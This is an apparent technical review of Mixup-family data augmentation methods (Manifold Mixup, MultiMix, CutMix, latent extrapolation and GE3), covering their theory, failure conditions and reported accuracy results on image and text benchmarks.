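$$g(\lambda z_1+(1-\lambda)z_2)=\lambda g(z_1)+(1-\lambda)g(z_2)$$

and decoding a latent average gives nothing but a Mixup image. A curved decoder doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. Suppose the encoder stores each angle as a number from 0° to 360°. Lines at 350° and 10° are close neighbours, but their average is 180°, which points the opposite way.

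Learned encoders also vary in how well they interpolate between images. Berthelot and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder tended to produce unrealistic images between the two originals. One trained to remove noise often faded one image into the other, as pixel averaging does. A variational autoencoder, which forces its latent vectors to follow a chosen distribution, produced realistic images of lines, but the lines rotated unevenly or the long way round from one original to the other. The researchers then trained a second network to guess the mixing weight from a decoded image, and trained the autoencoder to make that network output zero, as it would for an unmixed image. This gave much smoother and more realistic interpolations.

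Manifold Mixup doesn't produce an image, because an ordinary classifier has no decoder. The later layers receive an averaged vector that may not correspond to any possible input. Asking whether the mixed example lies outside the input hull makes sense only if some input would produce that vector.

#### Mixing the right quantity

Verma and colleagues also tested what latent mixing could achieve with a perfect encoder. They generated images from known factors, including the angle of rotation. Class 0 images had angles from −70° to −50° in training and from −30° to −10° in testing. Class 1 images had angles from 50° to 80° in training and from 10° to 30° in testing, so no test image fell within the training ranges. They compared Mixup on pixels with mixing the true angles and rendering a new image at the average angle. In another task, the label was the digit shown, a 1 or a 7, so it didn't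 depend on the angle.

| Task | No mixing | Mixing pixels | Mixing true angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class depends on the angle | 1.6% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Same, with the boundary between classes moved | 21.3% | 18.4% | 84.0% |
| Class is the digit, 1 or 7 | 63.1% | 66.1% | 99.1% |

Mixing the angles −60° and 65° with weights 0.7 and 0.3 gives −22.5° and a label of 70% class 0. Mixing this way fills the gap between the training ranges with images that look right and have roughly the right label. Pixel mixing only overlays the two images at their original angles, which did little for accuracy in the gap.

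In the second row, the labels don't follow the mixing rule. The researchers assigned test images between −30° and −20° to class 0 and those between −10° and 30° to class 1. Averages of the training examples place the boundary near 2.5°, halfway between the centres of the two training ranges, so the classifier wrongly assigns test images from −10° to 2.5° to class 0. If both classes are equally common in the test set, these mistakes alone produce an error rate of about 16%, and the researchers measured 16.0%.

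All the test angles lie outside the support of the training data, so these are large gains in extrapolation, and they come from the augmentation itself. But achieving them required a program that could render an image at any angle, and Verma and colleagues say the experiment doesn't represent how Manifold Mixup performs with learned layers.

#### Which layer to mix

Zhang and colleagues had also tried latent mixing in their comparison on CIFAR-10, always at one fixed layer, and found it worse than mixing pixels. The error rate was 4.4% at the earliest layer, 4.6% at the next and above 5% at the three deeper ones, against 4.2% for pixels. Verma and colleagues also found fixed layers worse than pixels on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 mixing after the first block was slightly better. Choosing at random among three places beat each of them alone on both datasets:

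| Where mixing takes place | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.3% | 76.4% |
| Input only | 96.7% | 78.2% |
| After the first block only | 96.1% | 78.7% |
| After the second block only | 95.2% | 76.5% |
| Random choice among these three places | 97.2% | 79.6% |

Mixing only after the second block was no better than not mixing. Manifold Mixup's advantage over Mixup therefore depends heavily on varying the layer, and averaging deeper vectors isn't necessarily better.

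### MultiMix

Mixup and Manifold Mixup produce one mixed example for each original in the batch, each on a line between two examples. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues, 2023) introduces MultiMix, which takes a weighted average of all 128 examples in a batch and repeats this about a thousand times per batch, with new weights each time.

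The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from two weights to any number. It yields a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the columns of *Z* are the latent vectors of the batch, the columns of *Y* their labels, and each column of Λ one list of weights, then the mixed examples are

$$\tilde{Z}=Z\Lambda,\qquad \tilde{Y}=Y\Lambda$$

By default, the mixing takes place just before the final classification layer. The earlier layers, which do most of the computation, process each image only once, and only the last layer handles the thousand mixtures. Training on ImageNet ran at 1,160 images per second, compared with 1,170 without mixing.

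Every point in the hull of the batch's latent vectors is a possible outcome, but most of the outcomes fall in a small part of it. With *b* examples and a Dirichlet parameter of α for each, the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a mixture from the batch's average is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{b\alpha+1}}$$

times that of the original examples. For *b* = 128 and α = 1 this is 9%, and the largest of the 128 weights averages only about 4%. Venkataramanan and colleagues draw α between 0.5 and 2 for each mixture, which gives a range from 6% to 12%. Nearly all of the mixtures therefore crowd around the centre of the hull, with labels close to the proportions of the classes in the batch. Ordinary Mixup at α = 1 keeps its examples at about 82% of the original distance.

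Even so, averaging all 128 examples gave 1 to 1.8 percentage points higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 than averaging pairs. Zhang and colleagues had gained nothing from mixing three or more images, but they mixed pixels. The researchers apply MultiMix to a random half of the batches and ordinary Mixup to the others, so the network still trains on plenty of examples that resemble one or two real images.

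With this combination, a standard network reached 81.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.0% for Manifold Mixup and 76.7% without mixing. On ImageNet, the figures were 78.8%, 77.5% and 76.3%. A competing method that aligns the features of two images before averaging them reached 79.3% on ImageNet. A denser version of MultiMix, which mixes separately at each position in the image and gives more weight to positions that seem to show the object, reached 79.4%. The figures for the competing method, Manifold Mixup and the unmixed network come from earlier published work, so small differences between them and MultiMix mean little.

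### The first accuracy gains

When Mixup appeared in 2017, it helped more on ImageNet when training lasted longer. It reduced the error rate of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. Zhang and colleagues reported that larger networks also benefited more. In recognising spoken commands, Mixup at α = 0.2 lowered the error rate of a larger network from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of a small one from 10.3% to 11.3%.

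Yun and colleagues later compared the methods under shared training conditions, with these error rates:

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 23.7% | 16.5% |
| Mixup | 22.6% | 15.6% |
| Manifold Mixup | 22.5% | 16.1% |
| CutMix | 21.4% | 14.5% |

These are the best results at any point during training, which makes every row look better. Manifold Mixup had no clear advantage over Mixup here, although Verma and colleagues had found one on both CIFAR datasets with other networks. Applying CutMix to latent features instead of pixels gave a slightly higher error rate on ImageNet, 21.8%. In all these comparisons the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the gains are inside the support of the training data.

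### Mixing in current training recipes

Many variants followed. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of combining images into nine groups and lists adaptations to text, speech and graphs. Mixup and CutMix are still the usual choice for training vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches.

Several papers use almost the same recipe, with Mixup at α = 0.8 and CutMix at α = 1. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) applies one or the other to every batch, with equal probability, "following established practice". *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same settings for three model families, and *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) keeps them even though it removes some other standard forms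 of regularisation. *Masked Swingers* (2026) studies models that first learn from unlabelled images, and applies mixing when fine-tuning them on labelled ones. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) applies CutMix, without Mixup, to 60% of batches in what it calls its modern protocol.

That so many researchers use mixing is weak evidence that it still helps. A paper about a new architecture has good reason to copy an established recipe whole, because changing it would make comparison with earlier models harder. Bassam and colleagues provide a direct test. They trained four vision transformers on ImageNet under matched conditions, with single-image augmentation or with mixing, and averaged the accuracy over three runs:

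| Network, smallest first | Single-image augmentation | Mixup | CutMix | Mixup and CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Wee | 77.9% | 76.2% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| ViT-Little | 79.4% | 78.6% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| ViT-Medium | 79.8% | 79.8% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| ViT-Betwixt | 80.3% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The smallest network was 1.7 points more accurate with single-image augmentation than with Mixup and CutMix, while the largest was 0.8 points less accurate. This fits the early finding that larger networks gain more from Mixup. Training took 110 passes through the data, whereas *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* uses 300, and longer training might favour mixing in the small networks too. There is a good case for dropping Mixup and CutMix when training a small network on a short schedule.

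## What does training on mixed examples do to the function a network learns?

The weighted average of two points is never farther from the middle of the data than the more distant of the two. Mixing therefore pulls examples inwards, so Mixup trains a network on points that are less spread out than the observed examples. *On Mixup Regularization* separates this contraction from the random noise that mixing also adds.

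### Shrinkage plus noise

Mixing image A with weight 0.3 and image B with weight 0.7 gives the same result as mixing B with 0.7 and A with 0.3. One can therefore always write the larger weight first. Call it $\theta$. It lies between 1/2 and 1, and a mixed input is

$$\tilde{x}=\theta x_i+(1-\theta)x_j$$

In other words, a random partner $x_j$ pulls the observed example $x_i$ at most halfway towards itself. Averaging over all partners turns $x_j$ into the mean of the data, $\bar{x}$, and averaging over all weights turns $\theta$ into its own mean, $\bar\theta$. The average position of the mixtures built on example *i* is then

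$$\hat{x}_i=\bar{x}+\bar\theta\,(x_i-\bar{x})$$

So each example keeps only a fraction $\bar\theta$ of its distance from the mean, and its label keeps the same fraction of its distance from the mean label. At α = 1, $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, so $\bar\theta$ is 3/4. Suppose the houses in a dataset have an average floor area of 100 square metres and an average price of £300,000. A house of 200 square metres that sold for £500,000 becomes, on average, a house of 175 square metres priced at £450,000.

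Individual mixtures scatter around this average position. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how widely they spread in every direction. The covariance of the scatter around example *i* is

$$\sigma^2(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top+\gamma^2\Sigma,\qquad \gamma^2=\sigma^2+(1-\bar\theta)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\theta$. The first part comes from the varying weight and the second from the varying partner. At α = 1, $\sigma^2$ is 1/48 and $\gamma^2$ is 1/12. Averaged over all examples, the first part becomes $\sigma^2\Sigma$, so the covariance of the whole mixed cloud is

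$$\Big(\tfrac{9}{16}+\tfrac{1}{48}+\tfrac{1}{12}\Big)\Sigma=\tfrac{2}{3}\Sigma$$

With α = 1, mixup reduces the standard deviation of the inputs to √(2/3), or 82%, of the original in every direction. In general, it multiplies the covariance Σ by (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is 0.86 at α = 0.2 and approaches a half as α grows. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs instead increases the variance in every direction. Mixup adds noise too, but it also shrinks the data, and the shrinkage has the larger effect.

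For a classifier, shrinking the labels amounts to label smoothing, an older technique that trains on slightly uncertain labels. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the average label is 0.775 for the right class and 0.025 for each of the others. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, label smoothing made a small network less confident, and Mixup made it even less confident.

A network that has trained on shrunk inputs and labels has to handle test inputs at full size. *On Mixup Regularization* therefore proposes shrinking each test input by the same factor and stretching the output back:

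$$\text{pred}(x)=\bar{y}+\frac{1}{\bar\theta}\Big(f\big(\bar{x}+\bar\theta(x-\bar{x})\big)-\bar{y}\Big)$$

The correction raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images from 77.7% to 77.8% at α = 0.5. It lowered accuracy on a version of ImageNet with corrupted images from 47.6% to 47.2%. On corrupted CIFAR images, it did worse as the corruption got stronger. The theory behind the correction covers only test data from the training distribution, where it helps very little.

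### Why a straight line stays where it is

Shrinking inputs and labels by the same factor leaves a linear trend unchanged. In the housing example, the price rises by £2,000 per square metre from the average house to the large one, both before and after mixing.

For linear regression this argument can be made exact. Let $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the error of a linear model on example *i*. The model's error on a mixture is $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j$, because the predictions and the labels mix in the same way. Averaging the square over all pairs and weights at α = 1 gives

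$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2+\frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

Ordinary least squares makes the first term as small as possible, and its errors average zero, so the second term vanishes. The same line is therefore best with or without Mixup. Adding noise only to the inputs would have flattened the line, as ridge regression does.

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for linear classifiers on Gaussian data with far more dimensions than examples. With 100 examples, about 4,700 dimensions are enough for Mixup and ordinary training to learn the same boundary with at least 98% probability. In both settings, Mixup doesn't change the predicted value or class at any point, however far from the data.

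### Penalties on the network's slopes

Networks can bend, and there Mixup does make a difference. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, describe it as a set of penalties on the network's derivatives. Take two classes with labels 0 and 1. The network outputs a score $f(x)$, which it converts into a probability $p$ of class 1, and the loss is

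$$\ell=\ln(1+e^{f(x)})-y\,f(x)$$

The label *y* enters this formula only as a multiplier. So a mixed label costs the same, on average, as one drawn at random: $y_i$ with probability λ and $y_j$ otherwise. Call the example whose label comes up $x_i$, and any other training input *r*. Mixup is then equivalent to ordinary training with unmixed labels on inputs of the form

$$x_i+a\,(r-x_i)$$

where *a* averages 1/3 at α = 1. In one draw out of four, *a* is above a half and the label belongs to the fainter of the two images. This matters, because always keeping the label of the stronger image gave Zhang, Cisse and colleagues no improvement over ERM.

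Expanding the loss in powers of *a* and stopping at the second gives the ordinary loss plus three terms:

$$R_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(\bar{x}-x_i)$$

$$R_2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(r-x_i))^2\big]$$

$$R_3=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)(r-x_i)\big]$$

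$R_2$, the easiest to interpret, penalises a score that changes steeply between one training input and another. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 where the network is undecided and about 0.01 where it is 99% sure, so the penalty mainly affects examples the network is uncertain about.

Mixup doesn't penalise the network's sensitivity to directions in which the training data don't vary. If the top left pixel is black in every training image, it is black in every mixture too, so Mixup has no effect on how strongly the network responds to that pixel. A test image with a bright pixel there is outside the support of the training data, and Mixup doesn't protect against a wildly wrong prediction.

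Within the support of the training data, ignoring directions in which the data don't vary is an advantage. For a family of models that includes logistic regression, Zhang, Deng and colleagues bound the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data from the same distribution. With mixed examples, the main term of the bound grows with the square root of the number of dimensions the data occupy. The comparable bound for a ridge penalty grows with the square root of the number of input variables. For data with 1,000 variables that lie in a 40-dimensional flat space, the term is five times smaller with mixed examples than with a ridge penalty.

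#### A penalty that can turn negative

For an example of class 1, $R_1$ penalises a score that rises in the direction away from the mean of the data. If the score falls in that direction, the term is negative, and the loss decreases as the slope gets steeper. Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) found that this happened for some CIFAR-10 images early in training. They also extended the expansion to derivatives of every order. Their method, MixupE, adds the absolute value of the first-order term to the Mixup loss, so that the added term always penalises steepness.

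On CIFAR-100, one network's error rate was 24.7% with ERM and 23.0% with Mixup. Adding MixupE's extra term lowered these to 22.4% and 20.2%. In place of slopes, MixupE uses the product of the network's errors and its scores, which is equivalent only under certain conditions, such as inputs with a mean of zero. The product also discourages large scores directly, and this, rather than gentler slopes, may be what lowered the error.

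Tests on deformed images were inconclusive about performance beyond the training data. A network trained with *MixupE* was right on 43.1% of images rotated by up to 40°, compared with 37.7% for Mixup. On images rescaled to 140% in the zoom-out test, it was right on 36.6%, compared with 41.8% for Mixup.

#### How far to trust the expansion

$R_3$ penalises curvature, but many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. The score of such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Its slope changes only at the boundaries between linear pieces, which an expansion around a single example misses. Mixup moves inputs a third of the way towards another image on average, so they often cross these boundaries.

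But the approximation works better than this suggests. *On Mixup Regularization* trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with an approximate loss that left out the curvature term, and its training and test results were close to those of real Mixup.

That paper expands the loss around the shrunk examples $\hat{x}_i$ instead of the original ones, and for squared error its main penalty has the form

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\lVert\nabla f(\hat{x}_i)-J_i\rVert^2$$

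with each direction weighted by the amount of noise in it. $J_i$ is the slope of a linear regression on the training set, with extra weight on example *i*. Noise on the inputs alone would pull the network's slopes towards zero. Under Mixup the labels move together with the inputs, so the pull is towards the overall linear trend. If a network leaves the data along that trend, it will predict well where the trend continues and badly where it doesn't. The penalty applies only at the shrunk examples, though, and the slope can still change farther out.

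#### Small changes to an input

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also proved that a low Mixup loss limits the harm an adversary can do by slightly altering inputs. In a second-order approximation, once the network classifies every training example correctly, the Mixup loss is at least as high as the loss under the most harmful change to the inputs up to a certain size. That size depends on the cosine of the angle between an input and the network's gradient at that input. In an illustration with 100 random examples, the smallest cosine after training was 0.061, which at α = 1 guarantees protection only against changes of about 2% of the input's length. Several examples had cosines above 0.8, which allows changes of 27% or more. The result therefore covers only points near the training data, most of them very near.

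### When a mixed example collides with a real one

Averaging a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can produce an image that looks like an 8, but mixup labels it half 1 and half 5. Guo, Mao and Zhang (*MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, 2018) call it manifold intrusion when a mixed input coincides with a real input that has a different label. They assume that every real input belongs to exactly one class. A mixture of two classes has a split label, so if it coincides with a real input, no function can fit both labels.

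Predicting quantities raises the same problem wherever the true relation is curved. For $y=x^2$, the mixed label is too high by

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)(x_i-x_j)^2$$

which grows with the square of the distance between the partners.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, trains one extra network to choose the mixing weights for each pair and another to tell mixtures from real images. The weights must keep the mixtures distinguishable from real images. Ordinary Mixup did worse than no mixing on four of eight image datasets, while AdaMixUp beat both on all eight. With a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images, for example, the error rates were 28.5% without mixing, 29.4% with Mixup and 26.7% with AdaMixUp. On the full CIFAR-100, removing the network that detects mixtures raised AdaMixUp's error rate from 21.0% to 24.8%. AdaMixUp also trains on the unmixed images, so its advantage over Mixup may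 not come entirely from how it mixes them.

#### Conditions for failure

Chidambaram and colleagues worked out when such collisions stop a network from fitting its own training data. Their simplest case has three training points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with classes 1, 2 and 1. The average of the two outer points lands on the middle point but has class 1. When the mixing weights are close to a half, two of the nine ordered pairs put a mixture of class 1 there, and only the middle point paired with itself gives class 2. The best continuous prediction there therefore gives the wrong class a probability of 2/3. A small network trained at α = 128 gave it 65%. At α = 1, where the mixtures spread out along the whole line, the network gave the wrong class only 16% and so classified the point correctly.

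In principle, a discontinuous function can always fit the original training points, because it can take the right value at each point and a different value right beside it. A continuous function can also fit them if each point has a small region around it that no line between examples of other classes passes through. Training on mixtures therefore stops a network from fitting a point only if the point lies between examples of other classes, the mixing weights often put mixtures near it, and the network is too smooth to give it a different value from its surroundings.

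Ordinary image datasets don't seem to meet these conditions. Chidambaram and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at α = 1024, where nearly all mixtures are even averages. Training accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ERM's, and none of the sampled mixtures came close to an image of a third class. This is evidence against Guo and colleagues' claim that collisions explain why too much mixing hurts performance on such data. Exact collisions with test images are impossible for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because every mixture lies inside the convex hull of the training set and every test image lies outside it.

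Collisions may be more common in latent space. When Guo and colleagues mixed just before the final layer, the extra network could barely distinguish mixtures from real examples, and the error rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 21.0% to 22.2%, still below the 25.6% without mixing.

Mixing can also give the same point contradictory labels, as *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out. Chidambaram and colleagues give an example with class 1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and class 2 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0), so mixing the first pair labels that point class 1 and mixing the second labels it class 2. Mixing only nearby examples avoids many such conflicts, but it also lost most of Mixup's gain in Zhang, Cisse and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10.

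### What mixtures teach about the space between classes

Mixing lines help the network place its boundary where all the lines through a region give more weight to the same class. Suppose every line that passes near a point runs from class 1 to another class, and passes the point in the half nearer to class 1. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a network that minimises the Mixup loss then assigns the point to class 1. Such points can lie up to halfway across the gap between the classes.

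They illustrated this with two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. Ordinary training produced an almost straight boundary that depended mainly on the horizontal coordinate, while mixup produced a curved one. Both classified the training points correctly, so they differed in the empty space between the moons. Mixup therefore changed the function outside the support of the training data, but in a gap with data on both sides.

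The experiment at α = 1024 also shows a network working outside the hull of what it was trained on. Pairing every example with a random partner produces, on average, one unmixed example per pass through the data. The network sees almost nothing but midpoints, yet it classifies the originals correctly. Three midpoints are enough to see that the information is there:

$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\frac{x_1+x_3}{2}-\frac{x_2+x_3}{2}=x_1$$

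This is an affine combination with a negative weight, and the corners of a triangle lie outside the convex hull of the midpoints of its sides. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that six or more random points can be recovered from their midpoints, even without knowing which midpoint belongs to which pair. They leave open why networks do something similar in practice. The originals are inside the support of the observed data, so the result doesn't apply to new kinds of input.

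### Learning rare features

Penalties and boundaries may not fully explain why Mixup works. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with different mixing weights for the images and the labels. In one version, they drew the two weights independently between 0.5 and 1. In another, they fixed them at 0.7 for images and 0.8 for labels. These versions did about as well as standard Mixup, or better. If Mixup worked only by making the network linear between examples, mismatching the weights should have hurt performance more.

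Their alternative explanation concerns features that occur in few examples. In their mathematical model, each input consists of several patches, one of which contains the feature that determines the class. This feature is usually a common one, but in a small share ρ of inputs it is rare. Some of the other patches contain a faint copy of a common feature, which may belong to the wrong class, and the rest are noise.

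Ordinary training goes through two stages:

1. The network learns the common features quickly, because nearly every example contributes to them.
2. It then has to fit the examples with rare features, and it can do so either by learning those features or by memorising the noise in each example.

In the model, ρ is about $n^{-3/4}$, so roughly ten of 10,000 examples contain a rare feature. Ignoring constants, the network then memorises the noise ten times as fast as it learns the feature. The memorised noise is useless on new examples, so the faint misleading copies determine the network's prediction, and it gets about half of the rare cases wrong.

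Mixup puts common and rare features in the same patch. A unit learning to respond to the common feature therefore also develops some response to the rare one, early enough for that response to outweigh the misleading copies. Zou, Cao and colleagues prove that the test error falls almost to zero at some point in training.

Mixup's gain comes early in training, so one proposal is to switch it off partway through. In experiments, this did as well as keeping it on, or better. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) also warns against mixing for too long, and notes that the Mixup loss can't reach zero even for a perfect model. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the lowest possible loss is about 0.45. The case for stopping Mixup early is hard to reconcile with the first ImageNet experiments, in which Mixup helped more when training lasted longer. The best time to stop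 probably depends on the dataset and the network.

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, use a similar model in which features have three degrees of rarity and one patch has especially strong noise. They compare ERM, CutMix and Cutout, which blanks out part of an image without replacing it. ERM learns only the common features. Cutout also learns the rare ones, because it sometimes removes the strong noise, which is the easiest thing to memorise. CutMix learns even the extremely rare ones and classifies new examples almost perfectly.

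CutMix works in this model because it assigns labels by area, even when a patch of grass gets labelled "dog". The network does best when every patch contributes about equally to the score, so it can't ignore a rare feature and rely on strong noise instead. It learns the noise just as evenly, but this does no harm because new examples have different noise.

Both theorems assume very small networks and synthetic data, and their test examples come from the training distribution. Even the rarest features occur in the training set. Mixing can strengthen a weak signal, but it cannot introduce a feature that no training example contains.

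### How CutMix differs from Mixup

CutMix copies pixels without averaging them, so the values at each position keep the mean and variance of the original data. Mixup at α = 1, by contrast, shrinks the data towards its mean, cutting the variance of every pixel by a third. CutMix does weaken the relation between pixels, because two pixels keep their usual relation only when both come from the same image. Close neighbours are more likely to do so than distant pixels.

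*FMix* (2020) found a corresponding difference in what networks learn. The study trained variational autoencoders on real images and on mixed ones, then estimated the mutual information between their latent vectors, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information with the real-image autoencoder was consistently lower for an autoencoder trained on Mixup images than for a second one trained on unmixed images, so the Mixup autoencoder retained less about the original data. Training on CutMix images instead raised mutual information above the unmixed level. A plausible reason is that CutMix keeps local detail intact. Autoencoders don't predict classes, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

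Although CutMix images often lie outside the hull, no pixel in them is ever brighter or darker than the extremes observed at that position.

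## How are examples placed beyond the data, and where do their labels come from?

A combination needs a negative weight to produce an example more extreme than the observed ones. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, tried such combinations on latent vectors some months before Mixup appeared. They combined only examples of the same class, so the new example could keep that class as its label. Labelling is much harder when the examples have different labels or when the label is a quantity.

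### Stepping away from a neighbour

DeVries and Taylor's method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the inputs and use its encoder to turn every example into a latent vector.
2. For each vector $c_j$, find the nearest vectors of the same class, usually ten.
3. For each neighbour $c_k$, make a new vector by interpolation (left) or extrapolation (right):

$$c'=c_j+t\,(c_k-c_j)\qquad\text{or}\qquad c'=c_j+t\,(c_j-c_k)$$

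4. Give the new vector the class label of the two originals and add it to the training set.

They set *t* to 0.5, so interpolation gives the midpoint between two neighbours. SMOTE, a 2002 method for enlarging rare classes, instead picks a random point between them. Extrapolation moves $c_j$ away from its neighbour $c_k$ by half the distance between them, to $1.5c_j-0.5c_k$. When they extrapolated between two sine waves and decoded the results, the new waves exaggerated the originals' differences in height and phase.

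A small classifier trained on the latent vectors had these error rates:

| Added examples | Spoken Arabic digits | Australian sign language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36% | 1.53% |
| Random noise | 1.10% | 1.67% |
| Interpolation between neighbours | 1.57% | 1.87% |
| Extrapolation from neighbours | 0.74% | 1.21% |

Extrapolation nearly halved the error on spoken digits, while interpolation raised it on both datasets. On MNIST, extrapolation in latent space lowered the error rate from 1.09% to 0.95%. Extrapolating raw pixels lowered it to 1.01%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the latent space.

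One likely reason for the difference is that interpolation makes a class look narrower than it is, while extrapolation makes it look wider. If examples are drawn independently from a class, a combination whose weights add up to 1 keeps the class mean and multiplies the covariance by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for a midpoint and 2.5 for $1.5c_j-0.5c_k$. Choosing near neighbours weakens both effects. DeVries and Taylor suspect that interpolation tightens the boundaries around classes and makes the classifier overconfident.

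In experiments with artificial data, extrapolation, which widens a class, helped only when the boundary between classes was complex. When a straight line could separate the classes, or one class encircled another, extrapolation hurt and interpolation helped. Pushing the inner class's points outward, for instance, moves them towards the surrounding class while they keep the inner class's label.

Decoding the new vectors into images caused a further problem because the autoencoder lost too much detail. Adding decoded extrapolations to ordinary augmentation raised a stronger CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate from 7.3% to 8.8%. When every training image also went through the autoencoder, the error rate was higher overall, but extrapolation lowered it from 13.6% to 12.0%.

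In all these experiments, the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The gains were therefore inside the support of the data distribution, even though the new vectors lay beyond their neighbours.

### Carrying differences over to other examples

Another construction takes the difference between two examples and adds it to a third:

$$\hat{x}=x_i-x_j+x_k$$

The earlier example of an affine combination produced (1,1) from (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in this way. The squared weights add up to 3, so if the three original examples are independent and from one class, the new examples spread even more widely than those of DeVries and Taylor.

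Kumar, Glaude and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look At Feature Space Data Augmentation For Few-Shot Intent Classification*, tested it on requests to voice assistants. The task is to recognise what a user wants, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. They kept only ten examples of one type of request, kept all the data for the others, and generated 512 new latent vectors for the rare type. Average accuracy over the different choices of rare type was:

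| Added examples | SNIPS requests | Facebook requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Copies of the ten examples | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Extrapolation | 95.8% | 89.2% |
| Difference added to a third example | 95.9% | 89.3% |

Copying the ten examples achieved about 97% of the improvement, and the remaining 0.2 or 0.3 points are well within the variation between runs. Without the comparison to copying, one would credit extrapolation with eight points. Teney and colleagues later isolated the same resampling effect for Mixup. On the complete, balanced SNIPS data, adding differences changed accuracy by at most 0.05 points.

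Kumar and colleagues also tried the Delta-Encoder, an autoencoder that compresses the difference between two examples of the same class into a few numbers, then applies that difference to a new example. On SNIPS it reached 95.9% when the differences came from the rare class itself and 95.3% when they came from randomly chosen classes. The latter was lower than copying achieved, so on these data, how one class varies was a poor guide to how another varies.

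#### Good-Enough Example Extrapolation

Wei (2021), in *Good-Enough Example Extrapolation*, bet on the opposite: that classes vary in similar ways. The method, GE3, moves the whole cloud of latent vectors of a source class *s* onto the mean of a target class *t*:

$$\hat{x}=x-\mu_s+\mu_t$$

Here *x* is an example from the source class, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the means of the source and target classes. The new vector gets the target class's label. If some travel news headlines give advice and others report an event, GE3 assumes that health headlines vary in the same direction and by the same amount.

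Wei took three text datasets and cut half of the classes in each to 20 or 50 examples. The baseline already copied examples until all classes were the same size, so resampling can't explain a gain over it. Changes in accuracy, averaged over the datasets and both class sizes, were as follows:

| Method | Change from copying |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation within a class | −0.5 points |
| Interpolation within a class | −0.2 points |
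| Difference added to a third example | +0.4 points |
| Gaussian noise | +2.7 points |
| GE3 | +4.6 points |

Plain noise did better than every method that combined examples within a class. GE3 did better still, and its advantage was larger when more classes were available to it. Its average gain over copying was 1.2 points on SNIPS, which has seven classes, 6.0 points with 41 classes of headlines, and 7.0 points with 64 classes of relations between words. Accuracy also rose with the number of source classes Wei allowed each target to use. The small number of classes in SNIPS may be why the Delta-Encoder gained nothing from other classes there.

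The result for extrapolation within a class is less certain than the others. The weights in Wei's printed formula add up to 0 instead of 1, which would put the new vectors near the origin. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, they didn't test extrapolation. Wei also cautions that the imbalance was artificial and that GE3 needs fuller comparisons with SMOTE and other methods before anyone adopts it as a standard method.

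GE3 can mislabel examples when classes have different shapes. Suppose a source class has latent values 0, 4 and 8, and the target class has 20 and 22. GE3 moves the source values to 17, 21 and 25. If a third class occupies the values from 24 to 26, the example at 25 has the wrong label. The target mean is also uncertain when the class is small. With 20 examples, its typical error in any direction is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of the class's standard deviation, and this error shifts every transferred example equally.

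*Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026) relaxes the assumption that any class can stand in for any other. It trains a generator of latent vectors that takes an embedding of the class label as input. When generating vectors for a scarce class, the generator then relies mainly on what it learned from classes whose labels have similar meanings.

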